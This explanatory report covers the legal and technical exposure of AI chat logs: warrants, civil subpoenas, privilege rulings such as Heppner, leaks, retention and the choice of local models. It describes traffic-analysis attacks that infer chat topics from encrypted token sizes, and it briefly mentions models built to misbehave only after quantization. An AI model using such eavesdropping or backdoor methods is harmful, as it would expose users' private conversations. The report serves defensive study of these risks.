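Lawyers who worry about such searches had few objections to this one because it sought a single account, there was plenty of evidence against the account's owner, and two people were very unlikely to have received the same long answers. Pfefferkorn is worried about later requests. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every user who typed a certain phrase, such as a question about a protest or an abortion. OpenAI's policy says that a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which should rule out a search that broad, but the company has not had to defend that rule in public.

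The method would suit a leak investigation well. A ministry that wants to know who leaked a memo already has a long and distinctive text. It could ask an AI company which accounts had uploaded that text, and the answer might include the source's account as well as the reporter's. The Maine warrant did not make this kind of request, and neither did the one that the FBI served on Musk's companies in January 2026. The second was an ordinary warrant for the Grok prompts of a man whom agents already suspected of harassing and threatening an acquaintance's husband. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI received the prompts behind about 200 videos.

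American law on searches of this type changed in June 2026, though the ruling concerned phone locations. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police cut the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three. Prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery. The government argued that the police had not carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, because Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, which holds that you can't expect information you give to a company to stay private from the state.

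The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The ruling compares location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as private even when they are stored on Google's servers. That reasoning fits a chat history at least as well, because chats are mostly the user's own writing. But the justices didn't rule on chats, and Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* tells companies to expect litigation over how far the comparison extends. The conference panel had warned a few months earlier that people who use agents or plug-ins from other companies might have a weaker claim, because more companies can see the data.

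The justices also left it to the appeals court to decide whether this particular warrant was valid. It is therefore still unclear whether police may ask a company who was in a certain place, or who typed a certain phrase, even with a judge's approval. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) lists this among the unresolved points. State courts had already split on whether police need a warrant to find out who searched for particular words. Colorado's highest court decided in 2023 that they do, and Pennsylvania's decided in 2025 that they don't. As Fallon notes, the Pennsylvania judges reasoned that people generally can't expect privacy in their Google searches. That view looks harder to defend after *Chatrie*.

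Winning on these points might not help the person searched. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence against Chatrie will remain admissible, because the officers relied on their warrant in good faith. Excluding evidence from a trial would help a reporter's source even less, because the harm is done once an investigator has the name. Whether a lawyer's prompts are privileged is a separate question, which courts have considered in cases such as *Heppner*.

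### Lawsuits between private parties

The government counts leave out civil cases. OpenAI's April 2026 instructions for civil subpoenas accept demands from two California courts, or from other states' courts if a California court endorses them. The demand should identify the account, for example by email address, since a name or IP address alone may not be enough. OpenAI says it tells users before disclosing anything, where legally possible. It may also refuse if the party asking is suing the user and hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user. A company that sues a newspaper over a leak would therefore normally start by demanding the reporter's chats from the newspaper. Running a model locally doesn't remove that risk, because a court can also order the reporter to produce files from a laptop.

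A user's chats can also be disclosed in a lawsuit between other parties. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they asked for 1.4 billion chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. A magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy and offered to run the searches itself, but the judge refused. *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (Schliep, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over tens of millions of logs. These may include the same 20 million.

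Under the order's safeguards, OpenAI removes personal details from the logs, and a confidentiality order restricts who may see them. It is unclear how well the removal works, and it is hard to do on free text. If a reporter pasted a leaked ministry memo into ChatGPT in 2023 and the chat ended up in the sample, removing the reporter's name would not disguise the memo. Any given chat is unlikely to be in the sample, and the people reading it would be publishers' lawyers and experts, who are interested in copied articles.

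The terms of service affected which chats the judge's order covered. The order included consumer chats but not temporary chats, deleted chats or anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. It therefore covered a freelancer's ordinary chats on a personal account but not a staff reporter's chats on a newsroom's Enterprise account.

### Leaks

Unlike legal demands, leaks follow no rules. The three that Access Now describes happened in different places, which matters for anyone trying to avoid a repeat. DeepSeek's own open database exposed chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. In OpenAI's case, an attacker reached users through a supplier and got data that included details of their browsers, which would help anyone planning a phishing attack. Access Now doesn't list chats among the data stolen in that attack.

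The third leak came from browser extensions that harvested chats, not from a failure of any AI company's security. Urban Cyber Security offered the extensions as VPNs, tools for hiding one's internet traffic. Researchers at Koi discovered the harvesting and found that the firm passed the data to data brokers. Zero-retention terms would not have helped. A local model usually would have, but some runtimes show their chat window in a web browser, where an extension with permission to read every page could read it too.

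Many popular AI apps also have few defences against somebody logging in as the user, Access Now notes, while Microsoft and Google offer multifactor authentication.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone watching the network can sometimes learn what a chat is about without decrypting it. Most chatbots send their answers a word or part of a word at a time. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length, because it adds the same fixed amount to every piece. An internet provider, a government, or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore record the sizes of the pieces and the time between them, and these patterns tend to differ by subject.

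Carlini and Nasr tested a timing attack on ChatGPT's website in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024). They used 40 questions about either programming or medicine. A small neural network identified the subject 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, is the study that got companies to act. It tested 28 commercial models with the more realistic aim of picking out the few people who ask about one sensitive subject. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings alone. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure in which 100% is perfect. They scored 82 to 84% on Google's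 Gemini models, perhaps because Google sends text in larger batches, and lower still on Amazon's.

A classifier's good score does not guarantee that it can be used to spy on a whole country, because sensitive questions are rare. If one chat in 10,000 is about money laundering and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent chat in a thousand, it raises ten false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this one-in-10,000 ratio and report that for 17 models an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20% of the target chats with no false alarms.

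That projection is uncertain because the published figures imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated chats. For an eavesdropper catching a tenth of the targets, one false alarm among those chats would have cut the projected precision (the share of flagged chats that really are about the subject) from 100% to about 2%, the figure the researchers report for Claude 3 Haiku. A single chat could therefore explain the gap between a model at 100% and one at 2%. The researchers advise reading the projections conservatively, but they also found that the attack improved with more training data, and a state could collect a great deal of it.

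They tested three fixes on especially vulnerable models:

- adding random-length filler to each piece of text, which lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%;
- sending the text in batches of five pieces, which lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%;
- inserting fake packets, which lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted the filler, as Cloudflare did after earlier research. McDonald and Bar Or think it probably makes today's attacks impractical, but it doesn't remove the leak.

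*NetEcho* (2025) extends the attack by trying to recover the text of conversations from the traffic, not just their subject. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges. They could tell which of ten models was answering 97.7% of the time, and which of six kinds of request a user had made 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The six were tasks such as summarising, coding and mathematical reasoning, so an eavesdropper might learn that someone is summarising a document, but not which one. These were laboratory results, and the attacker knew the possible models and kinds of request in advance and could see where each exchange began and ended.

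Those ten were open-weight models that the researchers downloaded and ran on a server. A newsroom that runs its own model on an office machine and lets reporters connect from home is therefore exposed to the same kind of eavesdropping, even though no AI company is involved. Only a model running on the reporter's own computer sends nothing over the network for anyone to measure.

### Few requests, aimed at particular people

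For most people, the chance that a government will obtain their chats from OpenAI is very small. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. In the second half of that year, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or one for every 9.5 million users. Including accounts for which it disclosed only other data, such as names and payment details, the rate was about one in two million. The two warrants whose details are public concerned child abuse and stalking, and each named or described a single suspect.

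An average over 800 million people is a poor guide to the risk for the few whom a government has reason to pursue, such as a reporter who has just published a leaked memo, because investigators choose accounts based on who owns them. The share of requests that concern journalists, lawyers or activists would be more useful, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes it. OpenAI disclosed chats in response to 62 requests in the second half of 2025, and the circumstances of hardly any of them are public.

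The counts also understate how much data gets out. They omit civil orders, the company's own referrals, and any national security requests reported only as ranges. They miss data that an intelligence service obtains by recruiting an employee or stealing a password, since it never files a request. They give no breakdown by country, and they cover only the companies that publish them.

A government interested in a particular reporter has easier places to look than AI chats. The subpoena in Jon's case went to Google and concerned an email. A reporter's mailbox and phone records probably identify more sources than the reporter's AI chats do, and moving only the chats to a laptop leaves those records where they were. But if the only copy of a chat is on the reporter's computer, the government has to go to the reporter, who will at least find out and can call a lawyer, unless officers take the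 computer.

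## Legal protection for prompts and documents

The law protects certain conversations and notes from disclosure, so people can sometimes refuse a demand for documents. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that this protection did not cover notes a criminal defendant had made with Claude. Other American judges have protected similar chats. All of these rulings concern hosted services, so people who run a local model have to infer from the judges' reasoning how a court would treat their chats.

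### Privilege, work product and reporter's privilege

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Neither has to reveal what they said, even if it would be useful evidence, so American judges read the privilege narrowly. It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts or documents. For example, a leaked memo doesn't become privileged just because a reporter sends it to the newspaper's lawyer.

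Work product is material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit or prosecution, such as a lawyer's notes of a witness interview. An opponent can sometimes get it by showing that they have a substantial need and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. Judges protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy more strongly than the facts in the file.

Reporter's privilege lets journalists withhold the names of their sources and often their unpublished material. In the United States it comes from state "shield" laws and some courts' reading of the First Amendment, so its strength depends on the court and the kind of case. Activists have no equivalent privilege of their own.

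Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so a client who shows a lawyer's letter to a friend usually loses the privilege in it. The law makes an exception for people who help the lawyer give advice, such as translators and accountants. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* explains that these helpers must work under the lawyer's direction and owe a duty of confidentiality. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, held that people waive it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Much of the argument about AI chats is over whether typing into a hosted service counts as disclosing information to someone else.

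### *United States v. Heppner*

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on the defence he might run. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home that November seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and the government agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

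In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff decided that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection applied to a defendant's chats with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between client and lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected prompts and answers, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

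Rakoff thought it was a closer call whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because his lawyers said he wrote the reports in order to talk to them. But they conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving it. Sharing the reports with the lawyers afterwards could not make the reports privileged.

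Heppner had typed information from his lawyers into a chatbot, and Rakoff held in a footnote that this waived the privilege in that information, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". This is the finding most likely to affect ordinary clients. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose the privilege in the email.

The work-product claim failed because Rakoff reads the doctrine as protecting a lawyer's thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

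When the judge ruled, the agents already had Heppner's notes under a search warrant that his lawyers did not challenge. The judge decided only whether prosecutors could read them. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) incorrectly describes the ruling as an order to hand the notes over. If Heppner had used an open-weight model on his own computer, the agents would have taken those notes too.

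If Heppner had used a local model, he would have had a better argument for getting the documents back unread. The model would still not have been a lawyer, and his lawyers would still not have asked him to use it. But the findings on confidentiality and waiver both rest on Anthropic having received the text. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes to share with a lawyer, because Heppner had shared his with a third party first. Reports written with a local model look a lot like those notes. However, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Heppner would probably have lost even if he had written the same material on a legal pad and the FBI had taken it from his desk before he gave it to his lawyer.

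According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a lawyer uses AI, when the tool isn't open to the public, when the provider has a different privacy policy, or when a client uses AI on a lawyer's instructions. A lawyer's own prompts seem the safest of these, since Rakoff describes work product as protecting how lawyers prepare a case. He also wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent, as a translator or accountant can. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* adds facts that the court didn't examine, such as whether Heppner had opted out of training and whether anyone at Anthropic would have read his chats.

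Rakoff's opinion does not mention local or on-premise tools. eRacks, which sells AI servers to law firms, wrongly tells customers that the court "noted enterprise/on-premise tools may differ", so its claim is not a good reason for a lawyer to buy a server.

### The criticism, and the rulings on the other side

Curl and Kshirsagar accept the result in *Heppner* but object to Rakoff's reasoning. They argue that he could have stopped after finding that Claude wasn't a lawyer. By also relying on Anthropic's terms, he put at risk the legal protection of any document that a client drafts or stores online, because Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms. Courts don't normally treat cloud storage as a waiver if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. In 2024 the federal appeals court above Rakoff's held that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable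 expectation of privacy in email.

Curl and Kshirsagar also worry about clients without money. A client who pays a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour to talk to a lawyer keeps the privilege, but one who uses an AI translator might not. The strongest reply is that a chatbot answers back, so it is more like a person one confides in than a filing cabinet. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling along these lines. Curl and Kshirsagar answer that the same company may store a document and run the model that reads it, on the same system, so a court can learn little about who can see the text from whether the software answers back.

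On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti reached the opposite result on work product in Michigan. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and it demanded everything about her use of AI tools. Patti refused the demand. He held that people who represent themselves can claim work-product protection, and that Warner had not waived it by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons".

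In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a discrimination case that an employee brought without a lawyer, Colorado magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. She distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by "another party or its representative", whether or not a lawyer is involved, and a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. Still, she made the plaintiff name any AI tool he had put the company's confidential documents into.

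In June 2026 the question arose over a subpoena to OpenAI. John Recchio was defending himself in a New York business dispute, and the plaintiffs had subpoenaed the company for his prompts, uploads and answers about the case. Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the Colorado reasoning persuasive and quashed the subpoena. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

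A day earlier, a Texas judge had read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in private and protected them as work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The judge still ordered disclosure of which documents from the lawsuit had been entered into ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026).

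These judges mostly avoided contradicting Rakoff directly, because their cases were civil and several involved people without lawyers. Judges do disagree about work product, though. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls that part of *Heppner* surprising, and Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites a magistrate judge in Rakoff's own court who had taken the opposite view in a civil case a few months earlier. All of these are trial-level rulings, which other judges don't have to follow. California courts could rule differently, since the state's privilege comes from a statute and, according to Advocate's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery*, no appeals court there has settled the matter.

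The favourable rulings are also narrow, because work-product protection applies only when someone expects litigation. If nobody expects a lawsuit, the Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York decisions do not protect a reporter who summarises a leaked memo or a client who asks a chatbot to explain a contract.

### What professional rules ask of lawyers

Privilege determines what a court can force someone to disclose. Lawyers owe their clients a separate duty of confidentiality, which applies even if nobody sues, and a regulator can discipline them for breaking it.

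Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adapted, sets out the duty of confidentiality. The association's Formal Opinion 477R lets lawyers send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it, which include checking the vendor and sometimes discussing the risks with the client. Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the same approach to generative AI. Neither opinion covers clients, who can paste a lawyer's advice into any tool they like. Curl and Kshirsagar want bar associations to make lawyers warn clients about this. Lawyers can already give this warning at the first meeting. They can also put any request to use AI in writing, because much in *Heppner* depended on the lack of a request from the lawyer.

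British and European lawyers owe similar duties, but the American rulings do not bind their courts. Solicitors in England and Wales must keep their clients' affairs confidential under their regulator's code. The Bar Council's guidance for barristers, first issued in January 2024, warns against putting privileged or confidential material into a generative AI system. In the EU, professional secrecy depends mostly on national law. Germany makes it a crime for lawyers to reveal clients' secrets and requires them to bind outside service providers to secrecy by contract. EU data-protection law separately requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on a lawyer's behalf. A lawyer who runs the model on the office's own machine has no AI company to vet or sign a contract with, but must still secure the machine.

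Attorney at Work's *AI for Lawyers* argues that with on-device AI there is "nothing retained anywhere", which is wrong for any runtime that saves a chat history.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work or have worked in American public defence, which represents people too poor to hire a lawyer. Confidentiality was the main concern for all of them, and 59% had not used AI for their work. They most needed help with evidence, such as hours of body-camera footage and, in one case, over a hundred thousand records. One asked for "a closed universe", where a lawyer could give the tool everything it needed. Another wished the work could happen without sending any data off site, which running a model locally would allow.

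The researchers recommend that lawyers run open models on their own devices, and argue that the prompts and answers would probably count as work product. That argument is sound for a lawyer preparing a case, but the protection comes from the lawyer's involvement, so the same lawyer's prompts to a hosted service would also have a strong claim to it. The better argument for a local model is that it keeps the evidence in the office. The researchers doubt that commercial legal tools reliably do this, since many send data on to a model that Microsoft or OpenAI hosts.

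Using even a local model can violate a court order. Two of the defenders explained that prosecutors hand over some unredacted material, such as warrants that identify informants, only if the defence agrees not to submit it to AI systems. That rules out even a transcription program that runs locally. In the Colorado order, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential documents into any AI platform "unless the AI provider is contractually prohibited" from training on them or passing them on. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no such contract, because the company that made it never sees the documents. Read literally, the order therefore forbids using a local model. But she issued it because of the risk from tools that collect and store data, which doesn't apply to a local model. A litigant under an order like this should ask the judge before using one.

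### Journalists' prompts as evidence of intent

A reporter's prompts can be damaging even if they reveal nothing about sources. David Bodney, a media lawyer, told the Howard Center in *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?* that a successful subpoena for them would provide "a roadmap into the reportorial process". In a defamation case, the plaintiff often has to show what the reporter knew or intended. A prompt asking a model to find whatever makes a minister look corrupt could suggest bias or ill will, and jurors may trust it over the reporter's later explanation.

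According to Bodney, the First Amendment gives reporters a better chance of withholding their prompts when they are subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit than when they are defendants in a defamation case. He compares prompts to journalists' emails, which he says could do more damage in a defamation case than the published sentences at issue. He advises reporters to assume that a court could see anything they write while gathering news.

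In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft, which *The New York Times* is suing, asked for the logs of the paper's AI tool, ChatExplorer. The judge refused because the logs were irrelevant and the demand disproportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025). Those grounds would give little protection to a reporter sued for libel, because a prompt about the plaintiff is plainly relevant.

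A local model changes none of this, because the plaintiff can still demand the chat log on the reporter's laptop.

### Keeping and deleting chats

Bodney advises deciding in advance how long to keep prompts, having a reason for that period, and applying it consistently. He has suggested that news organisations tie the period to the time limit for lawsuits. For example, they could keep notes for one year if people have a year to sue for libel, and perhaps for two if people have two years to sue for invasion of privacy. He calls it "terribly risky" to destroy notes or prompts just before publication, after the subject of the story has sent a threatening message, because a lawyer will ask in court whether the reporter deleted them out of embarrassment. Old prompts can also help a reporter by showing that the work was fair.

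For a local model, this means checking the runtime's history setting, because the default may be to keep everything indefinitely. Some newsrooms will prefer not to save chats, so that a search like that of Hannah Natanson's home finds less. This practice is easier to defend if it is a standing written rule than if a reporter adopts it when a lawyer's letter arrives.

Once someone reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, American law requires them to preserve relevant evidence, so any scheduled deletion of it has to stop. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can penalise a party that lost electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, if further requests cannot restore or replace them. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge may tell jurors to presume that they were unfavourable, or decide the case against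 that party. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Deleting a chat is more dangerous with a local model than with a hosted one, because the laptop may hold the only copy, whereas OpenAI may still have a chat that its user has deleted. Deleting the only copy destroys the evidence for good, and traces on the disk may still show that somebody deleted something. Nobody else will switch off automatic deletion for the user. Someone who wants to keep a prompt from the other side is safer preserving it and letting a lawyer claim privilege.

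*The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to pick documents for her to review but did not keep a complete record of them. A federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them.

### What changes when the model is local

With a local model, the user discloses nothing to an AI company. That removes Rakoff's basis for finding that Heppner's chats weren't confidential and that Heppner had waived privilege over his lawyers' advice. Running a model locally helps most with attorney-client privilege, which depends on secrecy, and least with work product, which several judges have protected even on hosted services. The benefit is smaller if the runtime sends searches to the web.

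Running a model locally also means there is no provider to subpoena. Recchio found out about the subpoena to OpenAI in time to fight it. So did lawyers for the defendant Kim, who asked a New York judge in June 2026 to quash a government subpoena to OpenAI, arguing that the results would expose privileged work (Inner City Press, 2026). Someone who holds the only copy receives the demand directly, even where a court would have ordered a company to keep it secret. In an American criminal case, that person can sometimes also refuse because handing over the records would be self-incriminating, an objection that doesn't work when a company hands them over. If a newsroom or charity runs the model on its own server, however, the demand goes to the organisation, whose lawyers may accept less protection than the reporter or activist would.

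The user can still be ordered to produce the records, and agents with a warrant can take them without asking. The user can then identify the documents quickly, claim privilege, and ask the government to set them aside until a judge rules, as Heppner's lawyers did. This is much easier if the user has kept privileged chats in a separate folder.

No court appears to have ruled on whether chats with a local model count as confidential under attorney-client privilege, whether reporter's privilege covers them, or whether an order restricting "AI platforms" applies to a program on a litigant's own laptop.

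## Choosing a model and a computer that can do the work

These legal advantages only help someone who keeps using the local model. If a laptop takes 20 minutes to write a poor summary of a memo, the reporter will probably paste the next memo into ChatGPT. So the model should suit the job. Transcribing an interview, summarising a memo and searching 300 files for leads make different demands, and it makes sense to look for the smallest model that makes few enough mistakes on the particular job.

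Local models can produce work that takes longer to check than to do, which is probably a common problem. In 2025 an intern at Galois, an American software research company, tried to get local models to turn a written description of a system into a simple simulator of it, because the client was a government contractor whose information could not go to a hosted service. Galois' *Privacy vs Power* explains that even models with 70 billion parameters couldn't read the text inside diagrams, which hosted models had read accurately in early tests. The local models also spent much of their time fixing the format of their own output. The team decided that supervising them took at least as long as writing the code by hand. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, and writing a simulator is harder than summarising a memo, but the same problem can still occur on any job.

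### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a usable speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. On most PCs that means the graphics card's own memory, and on recent Macs it means the "unified" memory that the whole computer shares. The arithmetic is simple:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus room for the context

At 4 bits, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 GB for its weights, one with 70 billion needs about 35 GB, and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB. Real files are larger because the people who quantize a model usually keep its most sensitive parts at higher precision. The software developer Simon Willison used a 17 GB "4-bit" file of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, 2026). At exactly 4 bits, the weights would take 13.5 GB, so that file averages about 5 bits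 per parameter. Galois suggests allowing half to two-thirds of a gigabyte per billion parameters.

The context is all the text the model is working on, including the user's documents and question, any reasoning the model writes out first, and the answer. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the runtime stores data in memory for every token in the context. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, needs about 0.33 megabytes per token at the usual precision. A context of 8,192 tokens takes 2.7 GB, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB, more than the weights. Newer models often need less memory per token, but a long document still adds to the total.

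Runtimes often start with a short context. LM Studio, the program Willison used, defaulted to 8,192 tokens, which is about 12 A4 pages by the conversion in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. If a leaked report is 40 pages long, the runtime may reject it or drop part of it, and a summary of the rest can look complete. Qwen 3.8 also used up the 8,192 tokens by reasoning about trivial questions. After Willison raised the limit to the maximum, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, because it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of output. Its makers had set the reasoning effort to "extra high" by default, but users can lower it.

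Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read the model's weights, since with an ordinary model it has to read all of them for every token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB a second, so a 40 GB model can't write more than about 14 tokens a second. In practice it writes 8 to 12, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs only a small part of the weights for each token, though all of them still have to fit in memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, and writes 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same chip. Speed on such laptops falls by 30 to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens.

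### What the computer costs

The table shows what the formula implies for computers on sale in late 2026.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | A computer that can hold them | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 billion | 6–7 GB | Laptop with 16–24 GB | Many users already own one |
| 27–35 billion | 14–18 GB | Computer with 32 GB or more, or a gaming graphics card | Card under $2,500 in August 2025 |
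| 70–120 billion | 35–60 GB | MacBook Pro or Mac Studio with 128 GB | Mac Studio from $2,499, but more with 128 GB |
| 284 billion | 142 GB | Mac Studio with 256 GB | Under about $11,150 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each | $44,598 |

The starting price comes from Evans (2026), in *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra*, and the price of the gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090, comes from the research group Epoch AI. Apple began selling a 512 GB Mac Studio in the autumn for $22,299. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines cost less than that, so each costs less than about $11,150. A trillion-parameter model would leave almost no memory on a single 512 GB machine for the context, the operating system or the extra bits in a real file, so it needs a second one. The server cards that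 AI companies use aren't cheaper. Galois put an 80 GB card at $10,000 or more, and calculated that DeepSeek R1, at about 400 GB, would fill five of them.

Prices in older buying guides may be out of date. Upgrading a Mac Studio to 512 GB of memory costs $15,500, about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. In *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, Dent (2026) tested an $11,299 version and judged it worth the money for only a few buyers.

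Most individuals probably don't need the bottom half of the table. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the models that would fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro in May 2026, with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored 47. Somebody had compressed it to 81 GB by storing most of its weights at about 2 bits. Qwen 3.6 27B, a 15 GB file, scored 46. GPT-OSS 120B, a 63 GB model released in 2025, scored only 33. On these figures, a newer small model usually beats an older large one, and the main reason to buy more than about 48 GB of memory is to have room for long documents.

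Those scores come from full-precision versions on servers. The article estimates that 4-bit quantization costs one to three points, which is small. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, gives a less comfortable picture from daily use. Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, bought a professional graphics card that paid for itself within three months, but still doesn't trust the Qwen models on it to work unsupervised. They sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or make things up, most of all when he quantizes them to fit a consumer card. Both accounts could be right, because an average score can hide occasional bad failures. (An attacker can also build a model that misbehaves only after quantization, so it matters who made the compressed file.)

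### Searching a leak on a laptop

The study by Hagar and colleagues comes closest to an investigative reporter's work. They tested three models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, all quantized to 4 bits and running in LM Studio on the 24 GB MacBook Air. They used two document collections. The 292 legal filings, permits, building designs and letters about Trump's Scottish golf course represented an investigation, and 64 articles and reports that Wikipedia cites on the environmental impact of AI represented a reporter's background research.

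The search assistant works in five stages, starting with an outline of the collection and ending with a finished brief. In the third stage, the model runs each planned line of search separately against an index on the laptop and drafts a report on it. Each claim in the report has a key that leads to the exact passage. The last stage merges the reports that passed a judging step. A run takes two to three hours.

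The researchers split the reports into single claims and checked each one by hand. They gave each invented claim up to three points for severity. The invention score is the average number of these points per report, so lower is better.

| Collection and model | Claims the cited passage supports | Invention score | Invalid citations | Planned searches completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and environment, Qwen 3 14B | 95% | 1.83 | 0% | 100% |
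| AI and environment, Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 8.57 | 10% | 79% |
| AI and environment, GPT-OSS 20B | 92% | 22.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Golf course, Qwen 3 14B | 98% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Golf course, GPT-OSS 20B | 100% | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |

Gemma has no golf-course result because it ran out of memory while making the first outline. On the other collection, 100% of its claims were counted as supported, yet it invented a good deal. The support rate must therefore leave out some invented claims, presumably ones with no citation. Similarly, GPT-OSS had no invalid citations on the environment documents but invented at least seven claims per report, a minimum that assumes every invented claim was critical. A reader who checked only the footnotes would have found almost nothing wrong with the least reliable reports, so it makes sense to check sentences without a footnote first.

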